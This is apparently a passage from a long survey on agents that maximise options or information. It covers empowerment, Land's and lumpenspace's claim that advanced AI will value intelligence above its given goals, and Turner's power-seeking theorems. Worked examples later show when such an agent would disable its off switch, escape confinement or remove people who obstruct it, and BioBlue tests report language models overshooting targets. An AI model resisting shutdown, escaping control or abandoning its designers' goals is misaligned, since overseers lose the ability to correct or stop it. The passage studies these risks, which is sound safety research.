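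Suppose an agent thinks eight worlds are equally likely. It learns nothing by pressing a button that would do the same thing in all eight. It gains 3 bits by opening a door that would reveal something different in each, because that identifies the true world. The agent has to open the door to get those 3 bits, whereas an empowerment-maximiser would get full credit for being able to open it.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview on the website of the AI research institute MIRI, Orseau pointed out another advantage of knowledge-seeking agents. Most learning agents have to divide their time between collecting known rewards and looking for better ones. A knowledge-seeker collects its reward by exploring, so it doesn't have to choose between the two.

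The original version works only in worlds without randomness. It rewards the agent for observations it considered improbable, and noise supplies these without end. Both agents that got stuck at the noise tile were of this type. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced improbability with *information gain*:

gain = H(beliefs before the observation) − H(beliefs after it).

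If the agent is certain that a coin is fair, the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit but an information gain of zero, because the result doesn't change what the agent believes about the world. Opening a box has an entropy of 1 bit and also a gain of 1 bit if the agent doesn't know which of two objects is inside. Only the newer version of the agent, which seeks information gain rather than entropy, ignores noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both versions eventually behave optimally in any computable world where nothing is random.

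Orseau and colleagues proved that the newer agent also learns to predict the effects of actions it never takes, and that it avoids traps it could not escape. Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a similar kind of curiosity, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions, so the agent gets no further reward from a pattern it has already learned.

The tests by Aslanides and colleagues show the strength and limits of the repair. Their information-seeking agent explored more of the maze than the two entropy-seekers, and by a wide margin when it had to learn the layout. In one run it had found over 90% of the maze after 440 steps, having come across the reward tile early and ignored it. When the agent knew the layout in advance, the location of the reward tile was the only thing it had to learn. Once it found the tile, it wandered at random. The entropy-seekers stayed at the tile because its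 unpredictable rewards were the only remaining source of surprise.

Rewarding information gain therefore deals with noise, gives an agent a reason to act, and makes the delusion box unattractive. But it treats every bit of information as equally valuable. Learning the exact position of every pebble on a beach could be worth more than learning how to cure a disease, if the pebbles contained more bits. The agent's aversion to traps protects only its own ability to learn, so it might permanently divert a river if doing so would teach it more than leaving the river alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* raises a more practical objection, that rewarding information gain is too specialised to help designers who want their agents to do other things.

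### Empowerment over the agent's own knowledge

*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to what an agent knows instead of to its surroundings. It gives the example of an agent in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. If the agent seeks control over its surroundings, it may build a wooden fortress that suits the forest perfectly but is useless when the agent moves to a desert. Knowledge of building methods and materials would be useful in both places.

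Their agent keeps a library of small programs, each representing a skill or an idea. It can change the library by operations such as combining two programs or altering the settings of one. *Representational empowerment* measures how much control these operations give it over the library:

RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z).

Z is the present library, ω is a series of operations, and Z′ is the resulting library. As with ordinary empowerment, the maximum is over all ways of choosing the operations. A library scores highly if the agent can turn it into many different libraries and can predict which one will result.

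Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with programs for playing melodies. They ran no experiment and estimated the numbers by hand:

| Library | Estimated variety (bits) | Penalty for unpredictability (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" and "down" | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| "Move" and "repeat" | 4.17 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Neural melody generator and "repeat" | 4.39 | 0.75 | 3.64 |

"Move" scores better than "up" and "down" because it is more abstract and can take more forms. The melody generator offers the most variety but loses points because 15 of its 20 possible changes are unpredictable, each producing one of the same two styles at random. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent would prefer "move" and "repeat".

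This conclusion doesn't follow from their formula. Empowerment depends on the best mix of operations, and an agent can use the unpredictable ones rarely. The best mix uses each of the five predictable changes a sixth of the time and all the unpredictable ones together for the remaining sixth, which is equivalent to six distinguishable results. Combining these with the three forms of "repeat" gives 18, or 4.17 bits, the same as for "move" and "repeat". Including unpredictable operations in a library doesn't lower its empowerment as long as the agent can avoid using them.

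Moving empowerment inside the agent also leaves the designer with the same kinds of choices. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which operations are available and how the difference between two libraries is measured, which correspond to the action list and sensors of an ordinary empowerment-maximiser. They suggest that an agent could learn both, for example by counting two programs as different only if they behave differently when run. How a program is written would then matter less, but the agent would still need a standard for which differences in behaviour count.

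The proposal addresses the hoarding of options by reintroducing tasks. A new program becomes a candidate for the library only after it has proved useful in a task, such as playing a particular melody. One part of the agent then maintains the library to maximise representational empowerment, while another part uses it to earn an external reward. The second part has a reason to pick one melody and play it, because the designer specifies which melody earns the reward.

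## The argument that advanced agents will value intelligence above all else

In Zhou and colleagues' proposal, the designer chooses a reward that determines what the agent's knowledge is for. In *Xenosystems*, the British philosopher Nick Land argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would not keep a goal set from outside, because it would come to want intelligence for its own sake. Land began *Xenosystems* as a blog in 2013, and a selection of the posts later appeared as a book. Much of it concerns neoreaction, an anti-democratic political movement, but the argument about intelligence doesn't depend on the politics.

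### How means could become ends

Land starts from Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Omohundro treats them as means to whatever else an agent wants, but Land claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", which leaves no further goal for them to serve. Malcolm Pollack quotes and criticises this passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). Land appeals to natural history: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Curiosity may be an example. It presumably began as a way to find food and avoid danger, but some people now spend their lives studying distant galaxies, which helps with neither.

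Land also argues that a mind that redesigns itself has to think about its own thinking, including what it wants, and that it won't become more intelligent unless it is motivated to do so. He calls this motivation the *will-to-think*. A thermostat can keep the same target forever because it never examines it, but Land thinks a mind driven by the will-to-think would eventually question a goal its makers gave it. He doesn't expect such a mind to be kind to people, and he regards the complaint that it would doom humanity as an expression of fear, not an argument that he is wrong.

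Competition is meant to finish the job. With that added, the argument has three premises:

1. Advanced agents acquire Omohundro's drives, whatever goals they start with.
2. When agents compete, those that want these things for their own sake beat those that want them only as means.
3. Self-improvement is the strongest drive, because a more intelligent agent is better at satisfying all the others.

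If all three are true, intelligence is the final goal that lasts.

### The 2026 restatement

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, develops the part of the argument about competition. Lumpenspace grants that intelligence doesn't make an agent moral and that very strange minds are possible, but distinguishes two readings of the orthogonality thesis. The essay accepts *logical orthogonality*, the claim that a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, is possible. It rejects *empirical orthogonality*, the claim that realistic training, self-modification and competition could plausibly end with a mind like that.

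Bostrom's version of the thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so most of this is compatible with it. Lumpenspace mainly disputes the prediction that a superintelligence would fill the universe with junk. Even if that prediction is wrong, advanced AI would not necessarily be safe, as lumpenspace agrees. A machine whose only goal was more intelligence could be just as indifferent to people as one whose goal was to make paperclips.

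The main new argument is that keeping a narrow goal handicaps an agent. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep a clear concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes completely. It has to go on wanting them after it learns that the desire was an accident of training. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. In everyday life this handicap is trivial, since people understand paperclips well enough to order them. Lumpenspace argues that even a small handicap could be decisive in a contest for most of the resources in the universe.

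The essay ends with a list of findings that would count against it:

- More capable models preserve their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
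- Reflection doesn't usually unsettle narrow goals, either in people or in AIs.
- One agent locks in a narrow goal before competition can remove it.

This makes the view easier to test than Land's original. But evidence that goals are unstable would not be enough to confirm it, because Lumpenspace, like Land, predicts that goals change towards valuing intelligence. A good test would therefore have to measure what an AI's new goals are, as well as whether its goals change. If reflection led one AI from paperclips to music and another from paperclips to gardening, both would have lost their original goals, but neither would have ended up wanting intelligence.

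### Wanting intelligence as a means

The first premise is widely accepted, at least for agents with ambitious goals. However, in the passage that Pollack quotes, Land lists the drives as self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He leaves out a drive that Omohundro and Bostrom both describe, to protect one's present goals from alteration. An agent with the full set of drives would try not to become an agent that wanted only intelligence, so the change could happen only by accident or because one kind of agent replaced another. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise.

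The usual objection to this argument is that an agent that values intelligence only as a means can pursue it just as hard as one that values it as an end. Suppose that an agent wants to have as many paperclips as possible in 50 years' time, that resources invested in self-improvement double every year, and that anything made into paperclips can no longer be invested. A unit of resources makes one paperclip if spent today, or about a quadrillion if invested for 50 years first. The agent should therefore invest everything until the end, just as an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would. The two behave identically for 50 years, so competition can't favour either.

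Some goals require earlier spending. An agent that had to turn 1% of its resources into paperclips every year would grow by a factor of 1.98 a year instead of 2. After 100 years it would have 37% as much as a rival that reinvested everything, and after 500 years less than 1%. An agent that preferred one paperclip now to two next year would spend everything immediately and have nothing left to compete with. Competition can therefore remove goals that require constant spending or quick results, but this gives Land's argument little support, because an agent with a narrow goal can also be willing to wait.

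The handicap Lumpenspace describes might put even a patient paperclip-maker at a disadvantage, depending on whether keeping its goal takes more resources as it grows. If keeping the goal takes 1% of the agent's resources every year, the agent falls steadily behind, as in the last example. If it takes a fixed amount, say one unit a year for an agent that starts with 100, the agent ends up 2% behind its rival and never falls any further. Storing a definition of a paperclip seems more likely to take a fixed amount, since the definition needn't get longer as the agent grows. Checking every plan against that definition might take more resources as the plans multiply.

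But an agent that valued intelligence would also need a notion of intelligence that survived changes in its understanding, and it would have to check its plans against that notion. Intelligence may be no easier to define than a paperclip. Legg and Hutter's score, the best-known attempt at a formal definition, can rank agents in almost any order depending on the choice of reference machine.

Lumpenspace replies that the objection about means doesn't settle which agents survive. On this view, survival under competition depends on whether an agent's whole system of motives holds up under reflection, new concepts and surprises, and real neural networks are too messy to keep a goal perfectly sealed off from everything else they learn. Suppose that a simple part of a paperclip-maker scores possible futures by their paperclips, while other parts make the plans. As the planning parts become more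 sophisticated, they might develop aims of their own and find ways around the scorer. Many AI safety researchers worry about this kind of failure too, so the two camps are closer here than they appear. But those aims could be anything that happened to go with high scores in the past, so the example gives no particular reason to expect the agent to value intelligence.

Human history is the only available example of intelligence growing far beyond the conditions that produced it, and both sides cite it. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, yet people invent contraception and build monasteries. Land takes this as evidence that a mind can't be enslaved to an outside goal, while safety researchers take it as evidence that designers will struggle to give an AI the goals they intend. Lumpenspace adds that an alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that its builders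 evolved to find food and mates. Critics answer that a rocket launch may be a display of status, like a peacock's tail. Lumpenspace accepts this and says it proves the point, since a simple drive for status has grown into rockets and abstract mathematics.

Contraception is a problem for Land's side, though. Evolution gave people desires for sex and companionship, but no strong desire to maximise their number of descendants. People then used their intelligence to keep satisfying the desires they had. Those desires are about as old and simple as any, yet they have survived several thousand years of reflection, including philosophy and physics. Some people come to love thinking for its own sake, but very few want it above everything else. Lumpenspace calls the human case weak evidence, which seems right.

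### A single winner, and rivals that barely think

An AI with a narrow goal might only have to win once, rather than survive endless competition. If it pulled far enough ahead, it could disable every rival and become a *singleton*, an agent with no one left to challenge it. After that, an inefficient goal would mean it made fewer paperclips, but it would keep its position. Lumpenspace calls this "the real crux" and doesn't claim that it is impossible.

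Lumpenspace replies that a singleton would still need a great deal of thought to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and keep its own copies in line. Lumpenspace also finds it odd that an agent could be clever enough to conquer everything and yet never notice that its goal was left over from training.

The need for constant thought shows only that a singleton would have to keep intelligence as a means to its goals. An agent can also notice where a goal came from without giving it up. Most parents know that evolution explains why they love their children, and still love them. The point about copies is stronger. If a singleton has to create billions of partly independent agents to run its territory, those agents could start to differ and compete, and selection would begin again among them. Whether this happens depends on how accurately an advanced AI can copy itself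 and how well it can police the copies, and nobody knows either.

The third premise also has a problem, because thinking uses energy. Suppose that a simple machine can copy itself in a day, while a more intelligent one takes two days because it has more to build. Starting from one of each, after 20 days there are about a million simple machines and only 1,024 intelligent ones. The extra intelligence has to more than make up for that difference, and it can't do so if both types live on the same easily gathered resources. Bostrom's sea squirt is in roughly this position once it has settled on its rock.

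A reader made a related objection in the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Ants are enormously successful without being very clever, even though they evolve slowly. Small software agents could copy themselves using almost no resources, mutate quickly and steal useful parts from their competitors, so a huge and varied population of them might beat a few very intelligent agents. Someone replied in the thread that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and if they were, people could change their surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

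That answer works for ants but is less convincing for the software, whose main advantage would be adapting quickly. A better reply is that intelligence often brings in more resources than it uses, by opening up new ones. Human brains use a lot of energy, but they let people exploit oil, rivers and uranium, which ants cannot. Evolution's occasional leaps in intelligence may have succeeded for the same reason. But this works only while there are new resources to find. If technology reaches its physical limits, more thinking will use energy without gaining any resources. The winners might then be something like interstellar locusts, machines with just enough intelligence to spread, copy themselves and consume whatever energy they reach.

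An intelligent group could build simple machines and direct them well, and it might defeat locusts that had no strategy. Intelligence would then survive in command of a mixed force, but only as much of it as the contest required. This would not establish the third premise, that more intelligence keeps winning without limit.

### The obliqueness thesis

Lumpenspace draws on the work of Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, but Taylor doesn't go as far as Land. She calls her position the *obliqueness thesis*. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. If they are orthogonal, the axes are at right angles and an agent can move along one without moving along the other. Land instead describes a diagonal, on which more intelligence always brings an agent closer to the same goal. Taylor thinks the truth lies at an angle between the two, so that becoming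 more intelligent tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones.

Omohundro's example of a traveller who keeps driving between three cities shows how intelligence can affect an agent's preferences without fully determining them. With three pairs of cities and two possible preferences for each pair, there are eight combinations. Two of these are circular, and a more intelligent traveller would notice the wasted driving and drop them. The other six each rank the cities in a consistent order, and further consistency can't show which order is best.

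Taylor rejects full convergence because the standard theories of ideal rationality leave open what an agent prefers and how probable it should consider claims that no evidence could test. The theories tell an agent how to update its beliefs and make its preferences coherent. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore agree on every testable fact and still want different things.

Taylor has several reasons for thinking that goals nevertheless change. First, working out fully coherent preferences takes too much computation for simple agents, so agents become coherent only as they become more intelligent. Second, an agent expresses its goals in terms of its picture of the world, and that picture changes as the agent becomes more intelligent. For example, someone who wants to go on living might assume that this means keeping the same body, then learn that their body is always replacing its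 atoms and wonder whether a perfect copy of them would count. The original wish doesn't settle this, and she knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying an old goal over into a new picture of the world. Third, people who think hard about ethics tend to notice that they treat similar cases differently, and they adjust their values to remove the inconsistency.

A defender of orthogonality could answer that these people are discovering what their values always implied. That is plausible in easy cases, such as a gold collector who learns that gold is the element with 79 protons and still wants the same metal. It is less plausible for survival and copies, where the earlier wish doesn't seem to have contained an answer. Taylor's main target is a strong form of orthogonality, due to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal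 adds no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. Her examples are stronger evidence against this form than against Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle.

Taylor's rough guess is that the true angle is only three degrees from Land's diagonal, although she says it is unclear what such a number would measure. Taken literally, a three-degree difference in heading would put a ship about five kilometres from its destination after a 100-kilometre voyage. Taylor expects something similar of agents with slightly different goals, which would act alike for a long time before diverging. A paperclip-maker and an AI that shared human values would both want to capture the sun's energy, build computers and spread across the galaxy. They might agree about priorities for the first million years or so, but they would differ over what to do with the results.

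If so, competition during those million years would have little to select on, which is the same problem the patient paperclip-maker poses for Land. The final difference would still matter enormously to anyone who cared whether the galaxy ended up full of paperclips or people. Land's view implies that trying to give an AI human values is pointless because they won't last, whereas Taylor's implies that some will probably change but it is still worth trying to influence which ones the AI ends up with.

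### The pill

Land also thinks people ought to side with intelligence, and he supports this by adapting an old thought experiment that AI safety researchers use to explain why an agent would protect its goals. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes killing and knows that he would kill people if he took it.

Land objects that this Gandhi's choice is too easy, because he can judge the change before it happens. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent. It may also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways he can't predict, because only someone who has taken the pill is intelligent enough to think the changes through. Land says the choice depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks we don't, and that refusing the pill is self-defeating.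 Taylor says she would take the pill.

This argument has some merit, because a person who refused to risk any change of values would have to avoid many books. Education is a weak, slow version of the pill. Students can't know in advance how it will change what they care about, and most of them are glad afterwards that they didn't refuse it.

But students can stop, argue with their teachers or change course, while Land's Gandhi gets one irreversible dose. Outside the thought experiment, he could look for a pill with a smaller effect on his values, take a tenth of a dose and see what happened, or spend a few years trying to work out which changes would be improvements. Each of these options uses intelligence, and a cautious person could choose any of them without being opposed to thought.

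Gandhi might also trust intelligence on some questions and not on others. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at finding ways to achieve goals, so a burglar who took the pill might become a much better burglar. Gandhi should expect the pill to give him better values only if greater intelligence tends to improve values, and Land can't assume that because it is the point in dispute.

Land also tries to rule out such replies by arguing that anyone who stops to think about whether to obey the will-to-think has already obeyed it, so only someone who refuses to reason can consistently reject it. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a philosopher attacks Land and his followers for holding a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". The charge fits this argument well, because if every objection counts as a form of agreement, no objection could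 ever show that Land was wrong. The argument also fails to show that anyone who reasons must value intelligence above all else. Someone who uses a map to plan a journey needn't want to own as many maps as possible, and a person can think carefully about how much intelligence to pursue and conclude that other things matter more.

When arguments cannot settle the matter, Land asks whether minds that improve themselves without limit will beat minds that hold back to preserve their present values. Pollack questions whether the answer would tell anyone what to value. He accepts that loyalty, justice and love may have evolved only because they helped genes to spread. But he argues that if nature is all there is, it sets no purposes for us and we are free to choose our own, such as the happiness of human societies. If there is some purpose beyond nature, he argues, Land has merely assumed that nobody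 could find it. Pollack sides with what Land dismisses as "monkey business". Land's own account of how values developed supports Pollack. If means can become final goals, then love of one's children became one in the same way as curiosity did, and its origin is no reason to rank it lower.

Suppose that the interstellar locusts really would win in the end. Anyone who thinks that winning shows a goal to be worth having must then accept that spreading and eating is the best goal. Most people who admire intelligence would find that conclusion absurd. But if they reject it, they must have some reason for valuing intelligence other than its success.

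Lumpenspace argues that a universe full of paperclips would be a dead end, while growing intelligence could produce understanding, beauty and new kinds of value, and that human brains may not be the only things able to produce them. One can find this attractive without believing any of the predictions about competition. But it is an odd defence of intelligence as the supreme final goal, because beauty and new kinds of value are things that intelligence might be good for, and only understanding comes close to being intelligence itself.

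## Resources, power and shutdown when one agent pursues options

Land expects competition to produce agents that want resources and survival for their own sake. A designer could build such an agent directly by giving it an option-maximising objective. To predict that an ordinary agent will gather resources, one has to argue that resources help with its goal, that the agent will notice this, and that nothing else it cares about will hold it back. For an option-maximiser, the prediction follows from the objective itself whenever more resources make more futures reachable.

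### Fuel on a grid

Suppose an agent on the open grid uses one unit of fuel per move and looks far enough ahead to use all its fuel. With 2 units it has 3.70 bits, as in the two-step example, and with 10 units it can reach 221 cells, or 7.79 bits. Going from 100 units to 101 adds only about 0.03 bits, but the gain never falls to zero, so the objective is *open-ended*, meaning no amount of fuel is enough. By contrast, a robot told to carry a parcel three cells might want a few spare units in case of accidents, but it has little use for a thousandth unit.

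A resource's value to the agent depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. If it counts only the next five steps, a sixth unit of fuel is worthless to it, unless it can push the fuel around and see where it goes, as with the box in Klyubin and colleagues' experiment. Money, computing power and running time would give the agent more futures to count under most choices of horizon and sensors, but not all.

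The logarithm in the formula also makes the agent cautious. Doubling the number of reachable states adds one bit, however many there were before. Suppose an agent with about a million reachable states (20 bits) could take an action that would either double that number or destroy the agent. The action is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20/21, or about 95%. An agent that maximised the plain number of states would accept anything better than even odds. An empowerment-maximiser would therefore take safe gains whenever it could but avoid most gambles that might destroy it.

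### What the power-seeking theorems prove

For agents with other goals, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal argument about instrumental goals into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

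R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could expect starting from s. E is the average over reward functions, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With eight states to choose from, the power is 8/9.

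The theorems concern what is best for "most" goals, where "most" has a special sense. Suppose an agent can end up in any of nine states, one of which is being switched off. Any goal that gives the nine states different rewards can be turned into other goals by shuffling the rewards among them. Across all possible shufflings, "off" gets the highest reward in one ninth of cases. If the agent cares only about which state it ends up in, it has a reason to stay on in the other eight ninths.

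Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, the first action leads to at least as much power under at least half of the shufflings. With some further conditions, it is also at least as likely to be the best action. They use a related result to show that in the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the real scoring system. The same preference for options can make an agent careful. A robot crossing a room will usually avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave fewer options.

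These results cover agents that always act optimally and can fully observe a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues say the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

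Turner and colleagues also show that seeking power can be the wrong move for most goals. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is the best move for only a third of random goals. Similarly, if a large railway station had trains to three towns and a small one got travellers to two of those towns sooner, most travellers would go to the small station. An agent that maximises its options would always go to the large one, because it isn't trying to reach any of the towns.

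### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of an AI takeover. He separates three claims that people often conflate: power may help with many goals, many agents may pursue it, and they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

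This is a good reply for agents with several goals, but a pure option-maximiser has only one, so it has no other goal to weigh against the money. The reply is somewhat stronger if option-seeking is only part of what an agent wants, for instance if designers add a small empowerment bonus to the reward for a task.

Thorstad's most general objection is that we can infer little about a real agent from how it would behave if its goals were shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the road far above robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. Similarly, training might reliably give an AI one of the rare goals that favour accepting shutdown. This objection doesn't apply to an option-maximiser, because the goal it actually has favours keeping options open.

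He also asks whether the danger would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it, so designers could lure dangerous agents inside. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis too.

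An option-maximiser can't give that answer, since it counts distinguishable states regardless of their value. If 8 states were available outside and 1,024 in Dreamland, an empowerment-maximiser would go in, because its empowerment would rise from 3 bits to 10. Dreamland is therefore a more promising trap for this kind of agent than for most others. But the agent would do even better with access to both. If it could come and go while the outside world stayed as it had left it, there would be 8,192 combinations, or 13 bits, so it would have a reason to keep the exit open. It would also want to secure Dreamland's electricity supply before going in.

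Thorstad's remaining objection does apply here. The theorems are about preserving options and avoiding shutdown, and a further argument is needed to show that an agent would disempower humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Whether this is true for an option-maximiser depends on how it measures options. An agent that maximised path entropy might keep people around for their unpredictability, while an empowerment-maximiser would favour keeping those who respond to it and removing those who obstruct it. Whether removing them was worthwhile would depend on the agent's abilities and the risk of failure.

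### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment anyway?

If the best possible reward-seeker turned out to maximise empowerment automatically, the distinction between ordinary agents and option-maximisers would matter much less. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it does. They study Self-AIXI, a version of Hutter's AIXI that learns partly by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Their central equation is

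variational empowerment = max [−Σ D(π*‖ζ)] + I.

Here π* is the optimal policy and ζ (zeta) is the agent's current mixture of policies. D measures the gap between them and is zero when they agree. The sum runs over the steps up to the horizon, and I is ordinary empowerment. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and D shrinks, so the left-hand side rises to its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that power-seeking can come directly from an agent's drive to keep control and reduce uncertainty, as well as from its pursuit of reward.

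The equation doesn't support that conclusion, because the maximum is over the approximation ζ, not the agent's location. *Variational empowerment* is a standard way of estimating empowerment from below, and a better approximation brings the estimate closer to the true value without changing that value. For example, suppose an agent on the grid earns its reward by sitting in a corner, where its two-step empowerment is 2.58 bits. If the gap between the estimate and the true value is half a bit at first, the estimate is 2.08 bits. Once the agent has learned the optimal policy, the gap is zero and the estimate is 2.58 bits. The agent has then "maximised variational empowerment" but is still in the corner. An agent seeking empowerment itself would have moved to the open grid, where its empowerment would be 3.70 bits.

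The derivation also has a problem with I, because it sets the action probabilities to those of the optimal policy rather than to the mixture that would carry the most information. If an agent's best policy is always to stay put, its actions carry no information, so I would be zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They say a pure reward-seeker might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeker would choose the region with many actions. That is true, but only because empowerment is part of the second agent's objective. Their warning that a curious AI scientist might seek power is reasonable for an AI whose designers add an empowerment bonus. The paper contains no experiments, and it assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that already gives some probability to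 the true description of its world.

### An agent with an off switch

Being switched off is the extreme case of losing options. Suppose an empowerment-maximiser can reach 8 states, or 3 bits of empowerment, if people leave it running. It can disable its off switch, but this uses some of its resources and leaves it with 7 states, or 2.81 bits. If someone switches it off, one state remains, or 0 bits.

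Let p be the chance that someone will switch it off. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can expect 3(1 − p) bits. It therefore disables the switch when

2.81 > 3(1 − p),

which is when p is more than about 6.4%. Treating shutdown as noise between the agent's actions and their results gives the same figure.

The threshold falls as the agent becomes more capable. If the agent could reach 1,024 states and disabling the switch removed only one of them, it would disable it once the chance of shutdown passed about 1 in 7,000. Making the switch harder to disable helps more. If disabling it put half the agent's states out of reach, the threshold would be 33% with 8 states and 10% with 1,024.

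An agent that maximises the entropy of its outcomes would tolerate more risk of shutdown, because uncertainty about whether it will be switched off adds to that entropy. With 8 equally likely states, it would leave its off switch alone until the chance of shutdown reached about 38%. This tolerance mostly disappears when the agent plans further ahead. If shutdown would deprive it of ten such choices in a row, the threshold is below 8%.

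Wissner-Gross uses similar reasoning when he predicts that such systems would resist confinement. He told io9 that one could even redefine general intelligence as the result of a process that tries to avoid being boxed. If an agent that maximises empowerment can reach 8 states inside a box and 1,024 outside, it gains by trying to escape as long as the risk of being destroyed in the attempt is below 70%. But if its model of the world includes nothing outside the box, it has no reason to look for a way out.

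A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley supports the same conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that it covers agents that have consistent preferences and no objection in itself to tampering with a shutdown button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed to what it expects if it is, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad again replies that many agents would also care about human welfare, but a pure option-maximiser wouldn't.

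A designer could try rewarding the agent for being off. If being off also counted as 3 bits, leaving the switch alone would always be worth 3 bits and disabling it would be worth 2.81, so the agent would leave it alone. But it would then have no reason not to switch itself off, and a larger reward would give it a reason to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the requirements for a good solution: the agent should shut down safely when told to, neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and otherwise do its job well.

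### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot that aims to do what is best for a particular person is considering an action, but it doesn't know whether she would like the result. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

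Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot gains by waiting because it learns something about its own objective from her decision.

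Whether waiting is better than acting depends on both the robot's doubt and her judgement. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40%. A robot that was 99% sure the action was good would wait only if she made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the person sends the robot information about her preferences. In that model, if her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

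An option-maximiser could be just as uncertain about the world and still have no such reason to wait. In the off-switch game, the robot's action may turn out to be worse than being off, and the person's decision protects the robot from that. For an empowerment-maximiser, being off scores 0 bits, the lowest possible score, so nothing a person could know would make shutdown the better outcome by its own standard. Its calculation includes the person only as the probability p, like the chance of a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot which treats a person as a chance event never does better by waiting.

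### Language models with quantities to manage

Thorstad thinks that language models understand human values too well to pursue a goal in absurd ways. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said no, for sensible moral reasons. But that answer doesn't guarantee that the model would behave well across a hundred decisions.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two other models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on long series of simple decisions. In each run, the model made 100 choices by replying with numbers, and could see the full history of its earlier choices and rewards. Each model had 10 runs per task:

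- In the *harvesting* task, the model took potatoes from a stock that grew back faster when more was left, and it lost points for large swings in the amount taken. Claude took too much for the stock to recover properly. GPT-4o mini often took too little, and in one run it was still cycling through 2, 3 and 4 potatoes when the stock had reached its upper limit.
- In the *single-level* task, the model had to keep one bodily quantity within 10 units of a target while it drifted at random. Both models mostly succeeded.
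- In the *two-level* task, the model had to do the same for two independent quantities. Both models sometimes pushed one of them far above its target.
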